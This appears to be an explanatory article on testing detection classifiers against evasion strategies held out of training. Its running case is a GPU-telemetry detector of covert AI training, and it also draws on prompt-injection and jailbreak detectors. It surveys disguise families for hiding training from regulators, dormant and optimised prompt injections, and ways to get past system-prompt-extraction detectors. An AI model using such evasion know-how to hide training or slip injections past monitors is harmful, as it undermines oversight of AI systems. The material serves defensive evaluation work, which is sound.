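# Testing detection classifiers against evasion strategies they were not trained on

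## Detectors, evasion and the reason for holding out whole strategies

A detection classifier, or detector, is a program that sorts activity into target activity, which somebody wants to catch, and benign activity, which is everything else. Examples include spam filters, malware scanners, the checks that tell a live voice from a synthetic one on a bank's phone line, and the filters that screen prompts for a chatbot. Many detectors are machine-learning models. Their developers collect and label examples of both classes, then fit a model that separates them.

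People trying to evade a detector have a reason to change their methods. A spammer whose messages stop arriving will rewrite them. The developer therefore needs to know how well the detector will handle disguises that were absent from its training data, and the usual way of testing a classifier measures this poorly.

### From score to decision

A detector typically computes a score for each example, often the estimated probability, between 0 and 1, that the example belongs to the target class. It flags the example if the score is above a *threshold*. Whoever runs the detector chooses the threshold and can change it later without retraining the detector.

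Suppose a company runs a spam filter over 1,000 messages whose true class it already knows, with these (invented) results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam (target) | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Ordinary mail (benign) | 24 | 776 | 800 |

The *detection rate*, or recall, is the share of target examples that the detector flags, here 180 out of 200, or 90%. The *false positive rate* is the share of benign examples that it flags, here 24 out of 800, or 3%. If the company lowers the threshold, the filter catches more spam and loses more real mail. Neither rate means much alone, since a filter that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 95.6% here, but a filter that flagged nothing would reach 80% on the same mail.

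A small false positive rate can also create a large workload. If only 10 messages in 10,000 were spam, the same filter would catch 9 of them and flag about 300 ordinary messages. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, describes a 1998 test of network security tools for the US defence research agency DARPA. They judged that hundreds of false alarms a day make such a tool almost unusable, so they plotted the detection rate against the number of false alarms at different thresholds, which is known as a ROC curve.

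Two summary measures don't require choosing a threshold. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen target example scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of target examples missed equals the share of benign examples flagged. Both are useful for comparing detectors, but anyone who deploys one still has to choose a threshold before seeing the new evasion strategy.

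### Evasion and hardening

An *evasion strategy* is a way of disguising target activity so that the detector labels it benign, such as misspelling the words that give spam away. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists demonstrations of spam filter evasion from 2004. Real evaders often use simple methods. In a case that NIST describes, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 deliberate evasions. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than running optimisation algorithms against the detector, which is the kind of attack that most of the academic literature covers.

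*Hardening* is the defender's reply: retraining or redesigning the detector with the help of the evasions found so far. The best-known form is adversarial training, in which developers generate evasive examples during training and add them to the data with their correct labels. Hardening can also mean giving the detector new measurements to work from. When attackers and defenders take turns, one cycle of new evasions followed by hardening is a *round*. Hardening against one attack may change how well the detector resists another, and that change is called *transfer*. It can be negative, as OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) reported for image classifiers. (NIST uses "transferability" for something else, the success of an attack built on one model against a different model.)

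Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the detector works but may be able to test inputs on it. For example, a spammer can open an account with a mail provider and send test messages to it. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has access to the detector's internals, as a spammer would with a copy of the filter. NIST strictly defines this as full knowledge of the training data, the model's architecture and its settings, with a range of "gray-box" cases between the two. Few real attackers know that much, but researchers study the white-box case because it shows how a system performs in the worst case.

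Attacks also differ in whether they target the detector under test. A *static attack* reuses an earlier evasion example unchanged, like last year's spam sent through this year's filter. An attacker designs or optimises an *adaptive attack* against the detector under test. NIST treats adaptive attacks as part of the white-box category, but an attacker can adapt without seeing inside the detector, as the spammer with the test account does. A white-box attack also becomes static if the defender retrains the detector and the attacker doesn't update the attack.

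### Why a random split flatters a detector

The standard way to test a classifier is to shuffle the labelled examples, set some aside, train on the rest and test on those set aside. In cross-validation, the developer repeats this several times so that every example is used once for testing.

Suppose the 200 spam messages in the table came from four campaigns of 50 messages, each with its own trick. If the developer sets aside a random fifth of the messages for testing, roughly 40 from each campaign end up in the training set and 10 in the test set. The test then measures how well the filter recognises the four tricks it was trained on. It gives no information about a fifth trick, however many messages the developer tests.

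In *ASVspoof 2015*, Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues (2015) criticized their own field, the detection of faked speech. Most developers trained their detectors on output from the same spoofing method they were going to test. Wu and colleagues wrote that results obtained this way exaggerate performance at best and hide the scale of the problem at worst.

Fomin (2026) measured a closely related effect in *When Benchmarks Lie*. Fomin pooled 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts, about 105,000 examples, and trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models. For one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.996. The AUC fell to 0.912 when each dataset was held out of training in turn and used for testing. Part of the explanation is that a classifier can do well by recognizing where a prompt came from. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious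 and five entirely harmless, so for those eleven, knowing the source is enough to know the label. A second classifier, which Fomin trained to identify the source, was right 96.6% of the time. Single-class datasets don't explain the whole effect, though, because a gap of 12.5 percentage points remained on five datasets with a real mixture of both classes.

One dataset can contain many evasion strategies, but the same remedy applies to strategies. In a *leave-one-strategy-out test*, the developer trains the detector on every evasion strategy but one, then measures what share of the examples of the omitted strategy it catches. The developer repeats this for each strategy.

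Holding out a strategy means removing all its variants from the training data, because any variant left in would expose the classifier to the trick they share. A group of such variants is a *family*, and a *fold* is one round of training and testing with one family held out. The benign examples also need to be split between training and test, because the detection rate on the held-out family means little without a false positive rate measured on benign examples the classifier wasn't trained on.

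### Where the method comes from

Machine-learning researchers call the general problem domain generalization, which means predicting well on data from a different distribution than the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common testbed called DomainBed because researchers had been comparing their algorithms under inconsistent conditions. In careful tests, ordinary training that minimises average error matched the state of the art across all seven of their datasets. One of DomainBed's procedures is leave-one-domain-out cross-validation. *SAND-mask* (2021) describes it as training one model per domain, each time on all the other domains and with the same settings, and then averaging the accuracies. DomainBed uses that average to choose the settings. Choosing settings can also undermine a detector test, because a strategy that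 the developer uses to tune the detector is no longer held out.

Security researchers have also tested detectors on kinds of attack missing from the training data. In the 1998 DARPA evaluation, developers received seven weeks of labelled network traffic for training, then two weeks of unlabelled test traffic that included new kinds of attack. At ten false alarms a day, the best systems caught between 63% and 93% of the old attacks, depending on the category. They missed roughly half of the new attacks in two categories, break-ins from outside and attempts to knock out a service, but had little trouble with new kinds of network scan, which resembled the old scans. How hard a new attack is to detect therefore depends heavily on how much it differs from the attacks in the training data.

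The 2015 ASVspoof challenge tested sixteen teams' detectors on speech faked by ten algorithms. The teams received examples from five of the algorithms, the "known attacks", while the other five appeared only in the final evaluation. The average equal error rate was 3.3% on the known attacks and 9.3% on the unknown ones. The team with the lowest error on unknown attacks (2.0%) ranked only tenth on known attacks.

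Four of the five unknown attacks generated the final sound wave with the same program as most of the known attacks. The fifth used no such program, and Wu and colleagues singled it out for error rates near 50%, about what guessing would give. This suggests that the shared program may have helped detectors catch the other four, but does not establish it, since the fifth attack differed in other ways too. Later editions of the challenge have used tougher attacks. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth edition, which included attacks that contributors had tested on stand-in detectors and, for the first time, optimised adversarial attacks.

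ASVspoof 2015 used a single division of its attacks. The SiW-M dataset introduced rotation to face recognition, with each attack type held out of the training data in turn. Earlier studies of unfamiliar attacks on face recognition had covered only one or two types, mostly printed photographs and replayed videos. For *Deep Tree Learning for Zero-shot Face Anti-Spoofing*, Liu, Stehouwer and colleagues (2019) collected 968 videos of 13 attack types, including masks, makeup and paper glasses, and 660 videos of real faces. In each fold they trained on 12 types and 80% of the real faces, then tested on the remaining type and the remaining real faces. No person's genuine videos appeared in both sets. They set the threshold from the training data, reasoning that nobody facing a new attack has examples of it to tune on. Their detector missed none of the printed photographs but 73% of the makeup that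 people wore to hide their identity, a difference that an average over the 13 folds would not show.

Other groups adopted the procedure. For a second face dataset, *On the Effectiveness of Vision Transformers for Zero-shot Face Anti-Spoofing* (2020) describes folds that exclude the attack type from both the training and development data, so the detector can't be tuned on the attack it will be tested on. OpenAI proposed comparing an image classifier's accuracy under an attack missing from its training with the accuracy of a model trained specifically to resist that attack. This comparison helps separate the effect of not having trained on an attack from the attack's general difficulty.

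Liu and colleagues distinguish *unseen* from *unknown* attacks in a footnote. An unseen attack is missing from the training data, but the designers know about it and could have had it in mind when they built the detector. An unknown attack is one the designers have never thought of. The paper then uses one word for both, as many papers do. Strictly speaking, holding out a strategy from one's own catalogue tests a detector only against unseen attacks.

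### The running case: is this GPU training a model?

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, combined the leave-one-strategy-out test with repeated hardening on a problem from AI governance. Several proposals would have governments register, limit or forbid the training of AI models above a certain size. A US executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Rules like these depend on someone being able to detect training. Graphics processors (GPUs) are used both for training models and for inference, which means running finished ones, so a developer might pass off training as inference. The detector has to determine whether a given GPU is being used for training.

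It works from nine readings that NVIDIA's GPUs make available through the company's standard management software, NVML, taken once a second:

- how busy the processor is, and how busy the memory is
- the amount of memory in use
- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor cores and of the memory
- the data sent and the data received over the link to the rest of the computer

None of these exposes the model, its training data or the code, which matters for any scheme that needs cloud customers to accept it. Polling them does not measurably slow the work.

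Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs, totalling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine GPU models ranging from a laptop chip to current datacentre hardware. The runs include 867 of training, 421 of which they disguised. Another 352 are inference, and the remaining 185 cover scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle machines.

They cut each recording into short overlapping windows, with 30 seconds as the main setting, and computed 166 features for every window. Most are plain statistics, such as the mean, spread and percentiles of each reading. Others capture patterns over time, such as whether the power draw rises and falls at regular intervals. In a separate check on 286 non-training workloads, 35% had a ratio of computation to memory traffic within the range typical of training, so the patterns over time are needed because a snapshot of the chip's activity isn't enough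 to identify training.

The classifier is a random forest of 400 decision trees, each grown with its own random variation, whose combined output estimates the probability of training. Its accuracy was 98.2%, slightly better than another tree-based method and well above the 89.8% of a simple linear model. A regulator looking for secret training could set a low threshold and accept false alarms, while a cloud company that does not want to accuse its customers could set a higher one.

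In a general test, the detector reached a detection rate of 98.9% with a false positive rate of 3.1%. Rahman and Tajdari present this as performance without an adversary, but the test covered 1,396 runs and only 983 of the 1,404 runs are undisguised, so it must have included disguised ones. They split the data by run, which keeps parts of the same recording from appearing in both the training and test data, but two runs with the same disguise can still be divided between them. The objection to random splits therefore applies to the 98.9% figure, which is little evidence of how well the detector handles a disguise that is new to it.

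Rahman and Tajdari ran the leave-one-strategy-out test on 20 families of evasion strategies, and detection rates ranged from about 43% to 100%. The families fall into six classes of technique: manipulating how busy the chip appears, reducing memory use, mimicking other workloads, passing training off as inference, spreading work over several GPUs, and white-box attacks. They developed these families over five rounds. In each round, they designed evasions to exploit the current detector's weaknesses, then hardened the detector.

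They consider two kinds of evader. One is a cloud tenant, who rents GPUs and controls only the software he runs on them. The other is a hardware operator, who owns the machines, controls all of their software and wants to hide training from an outside regulator. For both, training takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text, because the step that works out how to adjust the model takes twice as much computation as the forward step that inference also needs. An evader can spread that work out or do less of it. The detector also can't measure how much text was processed, and a large inference job can use as much energy as a small training job, so the extra computation is evidence of training but doesn't prove it.

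All of this assumes that the readings are genuine, meaning that the evader cannot switch off the monitoring, alter the values or feed in a recording of a harmless job. Software alone cannot guarantee this when the evader operates the hardware. Preventing the operator from reporting false numbers would require tamper-resistant hardware, a signed channel for the readings and protection for the monitoring program. The evasions also stay within PyTorch, a standard AI programming framework, so the results do not cover an evader who writes his own low-level GPU code.

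## Listing evasion strategies and grouping them into families

A leave-one-strategy-out test starts with a catalogue of evasion strategies, sorted into families. The developer decides which strategies to list and how to group them, and those decisions can change the result substantially. In one comparison by Fomin, a classifier caught 71% of harmful requests when its training left out one of two datasets of such requests at a time, and 45% when it left out both. The prompts and the training method were the same in both cases.

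### What the evader can see and change

The first step is to write a threat model that lists what the evader can and cannot observe or change. This list determines which strategies belong in the catalogue. A phrase like "a sophisticated attacker" is too vague for this purpose, because two people can disagree about whether a given strategy fits it.

A usable list appears in the work of Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*. Their detector, AdvGuard, looks for people trying to extract a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions its developer wrote for it. The evader in their study can:

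- send any queries, at any time
- mix them with innocent ones
- rewrite later queries in light of the chatbot's replies, including its refusals

The attacker in the threat model can't see inside the model, bypass the detector or coordinate several accounts. Nayan and colleagues later say that spreading queries over several identities might get around AdvGuard, but their tests don't cover this because the threat model excludes it. Readers can spot the gap because the paper lists the attacker's capabilities one by one.

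The running case needs one list of strategies for the cloud tenant and another for the hardware operator, who can also change how the machines schedule their work. The catalogue should record which capabilities each strategy requires. Otherwise a cloud company might think its detector has a weakness when only an operator could carry out the strategy. Rahman and Tajdari expect strategies to carry over reasonably well from one evader to the other because training uses extra energy in both cases.

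Giving the attacker a single extra capability can change the results. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model is processing, such as an email. One part of its detector estimates whether the input contains an injected instruction, and the other estimates whether the model will obey it. Attackers in the paper's threat model normally can't see inside the model, but in a harder test they had access to the detector's scores. On one task, an attack optimised against the second part cut the share of successful injections that the detector blocked from 94.0% to 73.3%. Another attack method with the same access got nothing through. The tests were small, with 50 examples per attack, but they suggest that a developer should try more than one strategy for each capability on the list.

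After fixing the limits, the developer lists strategies. One systematic way is to go through the detector's measurements and write down how the evader could alter each one with the capabilities he has. For example, some of Rahman and Tajdari's disguised runs shrink the memory in use, and others pad it. The developer should also list the strategies that nobody built, because the test will provide no evidence about them.

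### Whether the disguise works, and what it costs

An evasion strategy can ruin the activity it is meant to hide. For example, a spammer can misspell a message so badly that no customer understands it, and a filter that misses this message has let nothing harmful through. The developer therefore has to check that each disguised example still achieves the attacker's purpose.

The share that fails can be large. In one of Qin and colleagues' tests, 322 of 500 injected inputs failed to make the model follow the injected instruction, even though the developer's instructions contained no special protection. With the two most protective versions of those instructions, all 500 failed. A detection rate measured on these inputs measures how often the detector flags attempts, whether or not they succeed, which may be what the operator wants to know. Qin and colleagues wanted to avoid refusing requests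 that the model would have handled safely, so they ran the model on every attack, used fixed rules to decide whether it had obeyed, and counted the failed attacks separately.

In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) studied injected instructions that stay dormant until a later event, such as a particular phrase from the user. They counted an attack as successful only if the AI agent took a real action in the test environment, such as sending data, rather than just producing text that suggested it would. On average, the dormant instructions succeeded 16.5% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the same goals phrased as immediate commands.

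The equivalent check for hidden training is whether the disguised run still produces a trained model. The developer can compare its progress with that of an undisguised run on the same task. If the model has stopped improving, the run no longer belongs in the target class. Including it would distort the detector's measured performance, whether the detector caught the run or missed it.

The developer should also record how much each disguise burdens the evader, in units the evader cares about. For hidden training, these are extra time, chips and electricity. Rahman and Tajdari compare this burden to one that an earlier study predicted for covert cryptocurrency miners, who could disguise their work by doing less of it but would lose profit. A disguise that makes training ten times slower might still suit someone training a small model, but it would be a poor way to hide a very large run. For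 system-prompt extraction, the unit is the number of queries. Nayan and colleagues argue that paraphrasing or spreading out queries would raise that number, though they don't say by how much.

Recording the overhead of each evasion strategy also helps with grouping. Many strategies can be applied lightly or heavily, such as padding a training run with a little idle time or a lot. These versions differ in overhead and in how well they hide the activity, but they belong in one family because they use the same method.

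### Four things a developer can hold out

The table uses a spam filter to compare four ways of dividing up the same examples.

| Held out | Spam example | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| A variant | Misspelling by swapping letters for digits | Detection of a new version of a known trick |
| A family | All misspelling | Detection of a new trick, with related tricks possibly still in training |
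| A technique class | Every trick that alters the text, including misspelling, invisible characters and innocent padding | Detection of a new kind of trick |
| A data source | All spam from one mail provider's archive | Detection on mail collected elsewhere, whatever tricks it contains |

If the families are too narrow, the strategies in each one have near copies in the others, so every fold is easy. Holding out a broad family removes more from the training data and usually makes the fold harder. However, broad families leave fewer folds, and a single score for a broad family can hide a strategy that the detector nearly always misses.

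A large number of examples doesn't guarantee a variety of strategies. Szczepaniak and colleagues generated their dormant instructions by combining 32 sentence patterns, 10 condition words, 24 triggers and 104 harmful requests. All of the almost 800,000 possible combinations rely on the same trick, delaying the harmful action, so they form one family. To test their detector, DeFuse, on new examples, they split each pool of components 70/30, built the training prompts from one part and the test prompts from the other, and excluded any text that appeared in both sets. This is a careful test of new variants, but as they point out, it doesn't hold out the attacker's underlying goals, so password theft could appear in both training and test prompts in different words.

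Rahman and Tajdari held out families, each containing on average about three of their 59 distinct disguised workloads. When they left out one family, other families from the same technique class would usually have stayed in the training data, so their scores mostly reflect performance on new families within familiar classes. A wholly new class of disguise would be a harder test.

Grouping evasion strategies into families takes judgement, as two of the six classes show. One covers work spread over several GPUs, and the detector caught at least 99.6% of it. This may be because such work is hard to disguise, or because the multi-GPU configurations are so similar that training on some of them is enough to detect the rest. Leaving the whole class out of training in one fold would help to separate these explanations. The white-box class groups strategies by how the evader found them, which was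 by studying earlier versions of the classifier, rather than by how they change the readings. A white-box strategy that lowers memory use could therefore closely resemble strategies in the memory class.

### When the detector recognises the source

Fomin's experiment concerns the last row of the table. Its 18 datasets cover direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety rules), prompt injections and attempts to extract hidden information, along with ordinary emails and questions. Fomin merged two of them before the test, leaving 17, because both consisted of attempts to extract a password and used the same system prompt. Holding out only one would have left a near copy in the training data.

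For each of four language models, Fomin trained linear classifiers on the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it reads a prompt) and compared cross-validation with holding out whole datasets. The scores are AUCs, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Language model | Cross-validation | Dataset held out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
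| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The two AUCs in the last row actually differ by 16.9 points.) Under cross-validation, the four models score almost the same, with Llama last. With datasets held out, Llama is a close second and the two Qwen models are far behind. A developer who relied on cross-validation would have had no good basis for choosing among them.

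Six of the datasets came with official test sets. Llama's AUC on these was also high, at 0.997, but when Fomin held out the whole dataset, accuracy on the same six was 1.2 to 25.4 points lower than on the official tests.

Results for individual datasets varied even more. With Llama, the classifier caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, but only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. With the smallest Qwen model, it caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. How hard a family is to detect therefore depends on the detector, and a developer who changes the detector can't assume the old ranking of families still holds.

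To find out what the classifier relied on, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses activations as a much larger set of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. The classifier gives every feature a weight. Fomin then removed one dataset at a time, retrained the classifier and compared the weights:

retention of a feature = the lowest value, over all datasets, of (its weight without that dataset ÷ its weight with all datasets)

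Suppose a feature's weight falls from 2.0 in the full classifier to 0.4 when one dataset is left out. Its retention is at most 0.2, so most of its apparent value came from that dataset. Fomin called a feature a *shortcut* if its retention was below 0.5. By this measure, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts for Llama and 44% for Gemma. The result depends heavily on the cut-off, since 0.3 gives 14% and 0.7 gives 56%.

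Some shortcuts are hard to spot. Of the 14 that Fomin found for Llama, six separated malicious prompts from harmless ones well and would have looked like real signs of an attack. One of those six kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was missing. The other eight shortcuts barely separated the two kinds of prompt.

Fomin doesn't attribute the whole drop in performance to shortcuts. Removing the 14 shortcut features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. A second experiment removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. This made the held-out result 1.75 points worse, while removing random directions made almost no difference. The effect on individual datasets ranged from a gain of 21.4 points to a loss of 34.4. Removing the dataset directions should have helped if information about the source were separate from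 information about attacks, so some of the information that identifies a source also seems to help identify attacks.

That overlap may explain why standard remedies did so little. Fomin tried seven:

| Remedy | Change in held-out result (points) |
|---|---|
| Penalising the classifier for using information that identifies the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |
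| Giving small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| A milder version of the same reweighting | −0.5 |
| Giving attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless examples | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Removing shortcut features (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

Fomin didn't tune these exhaustively, so a better-tuned version of one might help more. For now, a developer is probably better off addressing the problem during data collection. Examples of each evasion strategy should come from several sources, and benign examples should come from the same sources as the target examples. For hidden training, that means recording disguised training and honest inference on the same machines.

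Holding out attack types doesn't remove this problem. Fomin notes that TaskTracker, an earlier detector that also used activations, held out attack types but drew its training and test examples from the same datasets. Holding out datasets has limits too. If two datasets were built in the same way, training on one will help the detector on the other, and the score will be too high. The procedure also doesn't involve anyone trying to evade the classifier, so a small gap isn't evidence that the classifier would withstand an attacker.

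### Are broad categories always harder?

Fomin also held out entire categories of prompt and compared the results, again using Llama.

| Category | Accuracy, one dataset held out (%) | Accuracy, whole category held out (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1 | 44.6 |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8 | 69.8 |
| Injections in outside material | 62.3 | 61.6 |
| Benign prompts | 94.2 | 90.5 |

Overall accuracy fell by 2.6 points. Most categories changed little, but accuracy on harmful requests fell sharply. The two datasets in that category produce similar activations, so training on one had helped the classifier with the other. Training on one jailbreak dataset evidently hadn't helped with the other, although the two share a label. Accuracy on one set of injections, hidden in emails, rose by 9.9 points when the other injection datasets were also missing from training.

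Holding out a broad category therefore makes a fold harder when the category's members resemble one another in the detector's measurements, but makes little difference when they don't. Fomin found that detection varied more within categories than between them. For instance, HarmBench and AdvBench both contain harmful requests, but the classifier caught 42.8% of the first and 90.8% of the second. A developer who reported only category scores would miss this difference.

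### Testing whether families differ

A developer can check whether attack types are near copies of each other by training a separate detector on each type and testing it on all the others. The results form a matrix, with training types as rows and test types as columns. A low score means that training on the first type did little to help the detector with the second. High scores in both directions suggest that the two types might be near copies. Transfer can also work in only one direction. For example, training on a heavy disguise may prepare the detector for a light one, while training on the light one doesn't prepare it for the heavy one.

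Rahman and Tajdari built a matrix of this kind for GPU models. Detectors trained on one datacentre GPU were consistently more than 90% accurate on another, but those trained on a consumer card often fell below 50% on datacentre hardware. The choice of GPU can also affect the scores for evasion families, because Rahman and Tajdari didn't run every workload on every GPU. If most recordings of a family come from one unusual machine, a poor score may be due to the machine rather than the disguise.

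Qin and colleagues built a matrix for six types of prompt injection. They trained the part of their detector that looks for injected instructions on each type separately, then tested it on all six, in four settings with different tasks and instructions. Every pair of training and test types had an AUC of 1.000, so they compared the pairs by *log-loss*, which measures how close the predicted probabilities are to the truth and penalises confident mistakes most heavily. Log-loss can differ even between detectors that rank every example correctly. It was low for every pair and lowest for a detector trained on a mixture of types.

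Qin and colleagues conclude that the detector isn't simply memorising the wording of one attack template, which seems right. But a leave-one-strategy-out test on these six types would produce a perfect score on every fold and add no further information. The six types behave like a single family for this detector, and a seventh type that works differently might not fit that family.

One detector's performance can vary across attacks that another detects equally well. On this data, PromptGuard, which uses only the text, had an AUC of 0.773 for one task and 0.999 for another, while Qin and colleagues' detector, which uses the model's attention to different parts of the input, had an AUC of 1.000 throughout. The developer should therefore build the matrix with the detector under test, and rebuild it after changing what the detector measures.

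If a developer relies on the matrix alone and merges every pair of strategies with high transfer, any new strategy the detector recognises will be counted as part of an old family. The only separate families left will be those the detector can't generalise between, so the held-out scores will be low because of how the strategies were grouped. High transfer should lead the developer to look more closely at how the two strategies work, and to merge them only if they share a mechanism.

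### What a near-perfect score can mean

Nayan and colleagues ran a leave-one-family-out test with four published methods of extracting system prompts. In each fold they excluded one method from training and tuning, then tested on about 2,000 examples, half of them attacks. AdvGuard caught 99.98% of the attacks on average and raised no false alarms.

The detector did less well on a test that should have been easier, in which no attack method was held out and attack queries made up a tenth of a larger stream. It caught between 91.14% and 100% of the attack queries, with a false positive rate of up to 3.4%. This isn't proof of an error, because the two tests differ in other ways. For instance, the held-out examples were graphs linking similar queries, whereas the other test scored individual queries. Still, the detector's better results on unfamiliar attacks suggest that something else made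 the held-out test easy.

One possibility is that the four methods are too similar to count as separate families for this detector. They produce queries in different ways, through paraphrasing, optimisation, a trained agent and random mutation, but all of them tend to send many related queries, and AdvGuard's graphs record those relationships. In Nayan and colleagues' data, the attack sequences form tight clusters that are well separated from ordinary use. A more informative fold would hold out a method whose queries have little in common. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that AdvGuard may be less sensitive to heavily obfuscated or varied queries.

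The benign examples can also be too easy. If they are mostly unrelated questions, a classifier can separate the classes by repetition alone. Long conversations about one subject are a better test, because honest users also ask series of similar questions. When Nayan and colleagues mixed all four methods into real chatbot conversations from the WildChat dataset, the false positive rate was 3.4%.

When Szczepaniak and colleagues tested DeFuse on unseen prompts on their own, its AUC was 0.9999. They warn that an AUC so close to 1.0 can't show whether a classifier has really generalised or has learned a shortcut, and they caution against reading it as a prediction of performance in use. Their benign examples were emails from the Enron corpus, so almost any difference between a generated command and an office email could have produced that score. When they placed the prompts inside 100-word emails,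 the AUC fell to 0.977, and DeFuse caught 88.0% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 4.7%. They do not claim that DeFuse generalises to ordinary, immediate injections, because the harmful requests in that test set had all appeared in training.

A near-perfect score may still be genuine. Some activities leave a trace that no disguise in the catalogue can remove, and a detector that measures that trace will catch every family. To support that explanation, the developer has to rule out near copies, shared text and easy benign examples as causes of the score.

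### Deciding whether two strategies belong to one family

The developer can settle most cases with the following steps, using an early version of the detector where a step requires one.

1. Write one sentence for each strategy saying what it changes and why that should lower the detector's score. If the sentences differ only in wording or settings, put the strategies in one family.
2. Look for shared components, such as templates, code or harmful requests. If the detector could recognise a component, rebuild one of the strategies without it or hold the two out together.
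3. Compare the sources. If each strategy comes from a different machine or dataset, collect both from the same places, with benign examples to match, before drawing any conclusion.
4. Train on each strategy alone and test on the other. If transfer is low in either direction and the mechanisms differ, keep them apart.
5. If transfer is high both ways but the mechanisms look different, run the test with the strategies separate and again with them merged, and publish both results. A large drop after merging means that each was preparing the detector for the other.
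6. Fix the grouping, and write down the reasons for it, before computing the held-out scores of the final detector.

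## Running the leave-one-strategy-out test and reading its scores

Once the developer has chosen the families, the test is a short loop. Keeping information about the held-out family from reaching the detector takes more care, as does choosing a summary of the scores that fits the question.

### The procedure

1. Fix the families, the features and the highest acceptable false positive rate, and write them down.
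2. Divide the benign runs into three parts: one for training, one for setting the threshold and one for testing. Keep all the time windows of a run in the same part.
3. Remove one family from the data, with all its variants.
4. Choose the type of model and its settings using only the data that remains. One way is to leave out each remaining family in turn and keep the settings that do best on average.
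5. Train a detector with those settings on the remaining families, the undisguised target runs and the benign training runs.
6. Score the benign runs reserved for the threshold, and set the threshold so that the detector flags no more than the acceptable share of them.
7. Score the held-out family and the benign test runs. Record the detection rate for each variant, and the false positive rate.
8. Repeat steps 3 to 7 for every family, then repeat everything with several random seeds.
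9. Publish the scores of every fold alongside any average.

All the windows from a run have to go in the same set, either training or test, because neighbouring windows contain much of the same data. Rahman and Tajdari start a new 30-second window every 15 seconds, so each window shares half its readings with the next. Their general test used 26,496 windows from 1,396 runs, or about 19 per run. If they had set aside a random fifth of the windows for testing, more than nine in ten test windows would have had an immediate neighbour in the training data. They avoided this by splitting the data by run.

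Step 4 puts one leave-one-strategy-out test inside another. With 20 families, each fold contains 19 smaller folds, so the developer trains 380 detectors for each group of settings considered. This takes little compute for a random forest, but the developer of a large neural network might have to leave out several families at a time in the inner loop.

The threshold is set using only benign examples. For a false positive rate of 1%, it is the score that 99% of them fall below. Estimating it well takes many benign runs. Rahman and Tajdari's corpus has 537, and in a third of it, 179 runs, only one or two would score above a 1% threshold, so the true rate could easily be twice the intended one. Cutting the runs into more windows helps less than it seems, because windows from the same run resemble each other.

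The score from a single run can also depend heavily on random choices. MTK, a detector for jailbreak prompts, compares a language model's internal representation of a prompt with its representations of 1,600 reference prompts. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested MTK on twelve families of jailbreak. One of them, SAA, adds an optimised string of text to a harmful request. With the language model Mistral and the random seed that MTK's developers had released, MTK caught every SAA prompt, but its median detection rate over 50 seeds was 30.3%. When Tehabsim and colleagues kept the test prompts fixed and redrew only the reference prompts, the detection rate for this fold ranged from 0% to 100%.

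### How information about the held-out family leaks in

Leakage occurs when information from the test data influences the detector. Deleting a family's examples from the training data prevents only the most obvious kind. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026), which compared detectors of malicious prompts, kept three test collections out of not only model fitting but also feature design, model selection and threshold tuning.

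Model selection belongs on that list because the best detector can change from one test to the next. In Akinrele and Gowda's comparison, fine-tuned language models did best on the main held-out collection, but a simple model based on word frequencies remained competitive on a collection whose harmless prompts contained suspicious wording. If a developer tries several models and reports the best held-out score, that score will be too high.

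A small change in threshold can greatly change how many attacks a classifier catches. With Llama-2 as the language model, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA prompts at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. Developers facing a new attack don't have its scores, so they can't use them to justify accepting two more percentage points of false positives.

Leakage through features is harder to spot, because a feature contains no examples. Some of Akinrele and Gowda's features are hand-written rules with fixed weights, such as one that adds 3.6 points to a prompt's risk score for an attempt to override earlier instructions. Somebody who had read the test attacks could write rules to match them, and the detector would still be built around those attacks even if they were all removed from the training data.

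This partly happened in the running case. After the third round of attacks, Rahman and Tajdari added features for cumulative energy and for how closely power draw follows memory use. After the fifth, they added features that describe how memory use rises and levels off at the start of a run. They explain that they added the memory features because an evasion strategy had fooled an earlier classifier by claiming memory before it was needed. The later folds remove a family's examples but keep the features that the designers added after seeing it. The held-out scores for rounds 3 and 5 therefore measure detection of strategies that the classifier hadn't trained on but its designers had studied. A strategy the designers hadn't seen might evade the detector more often than these scores suggest.

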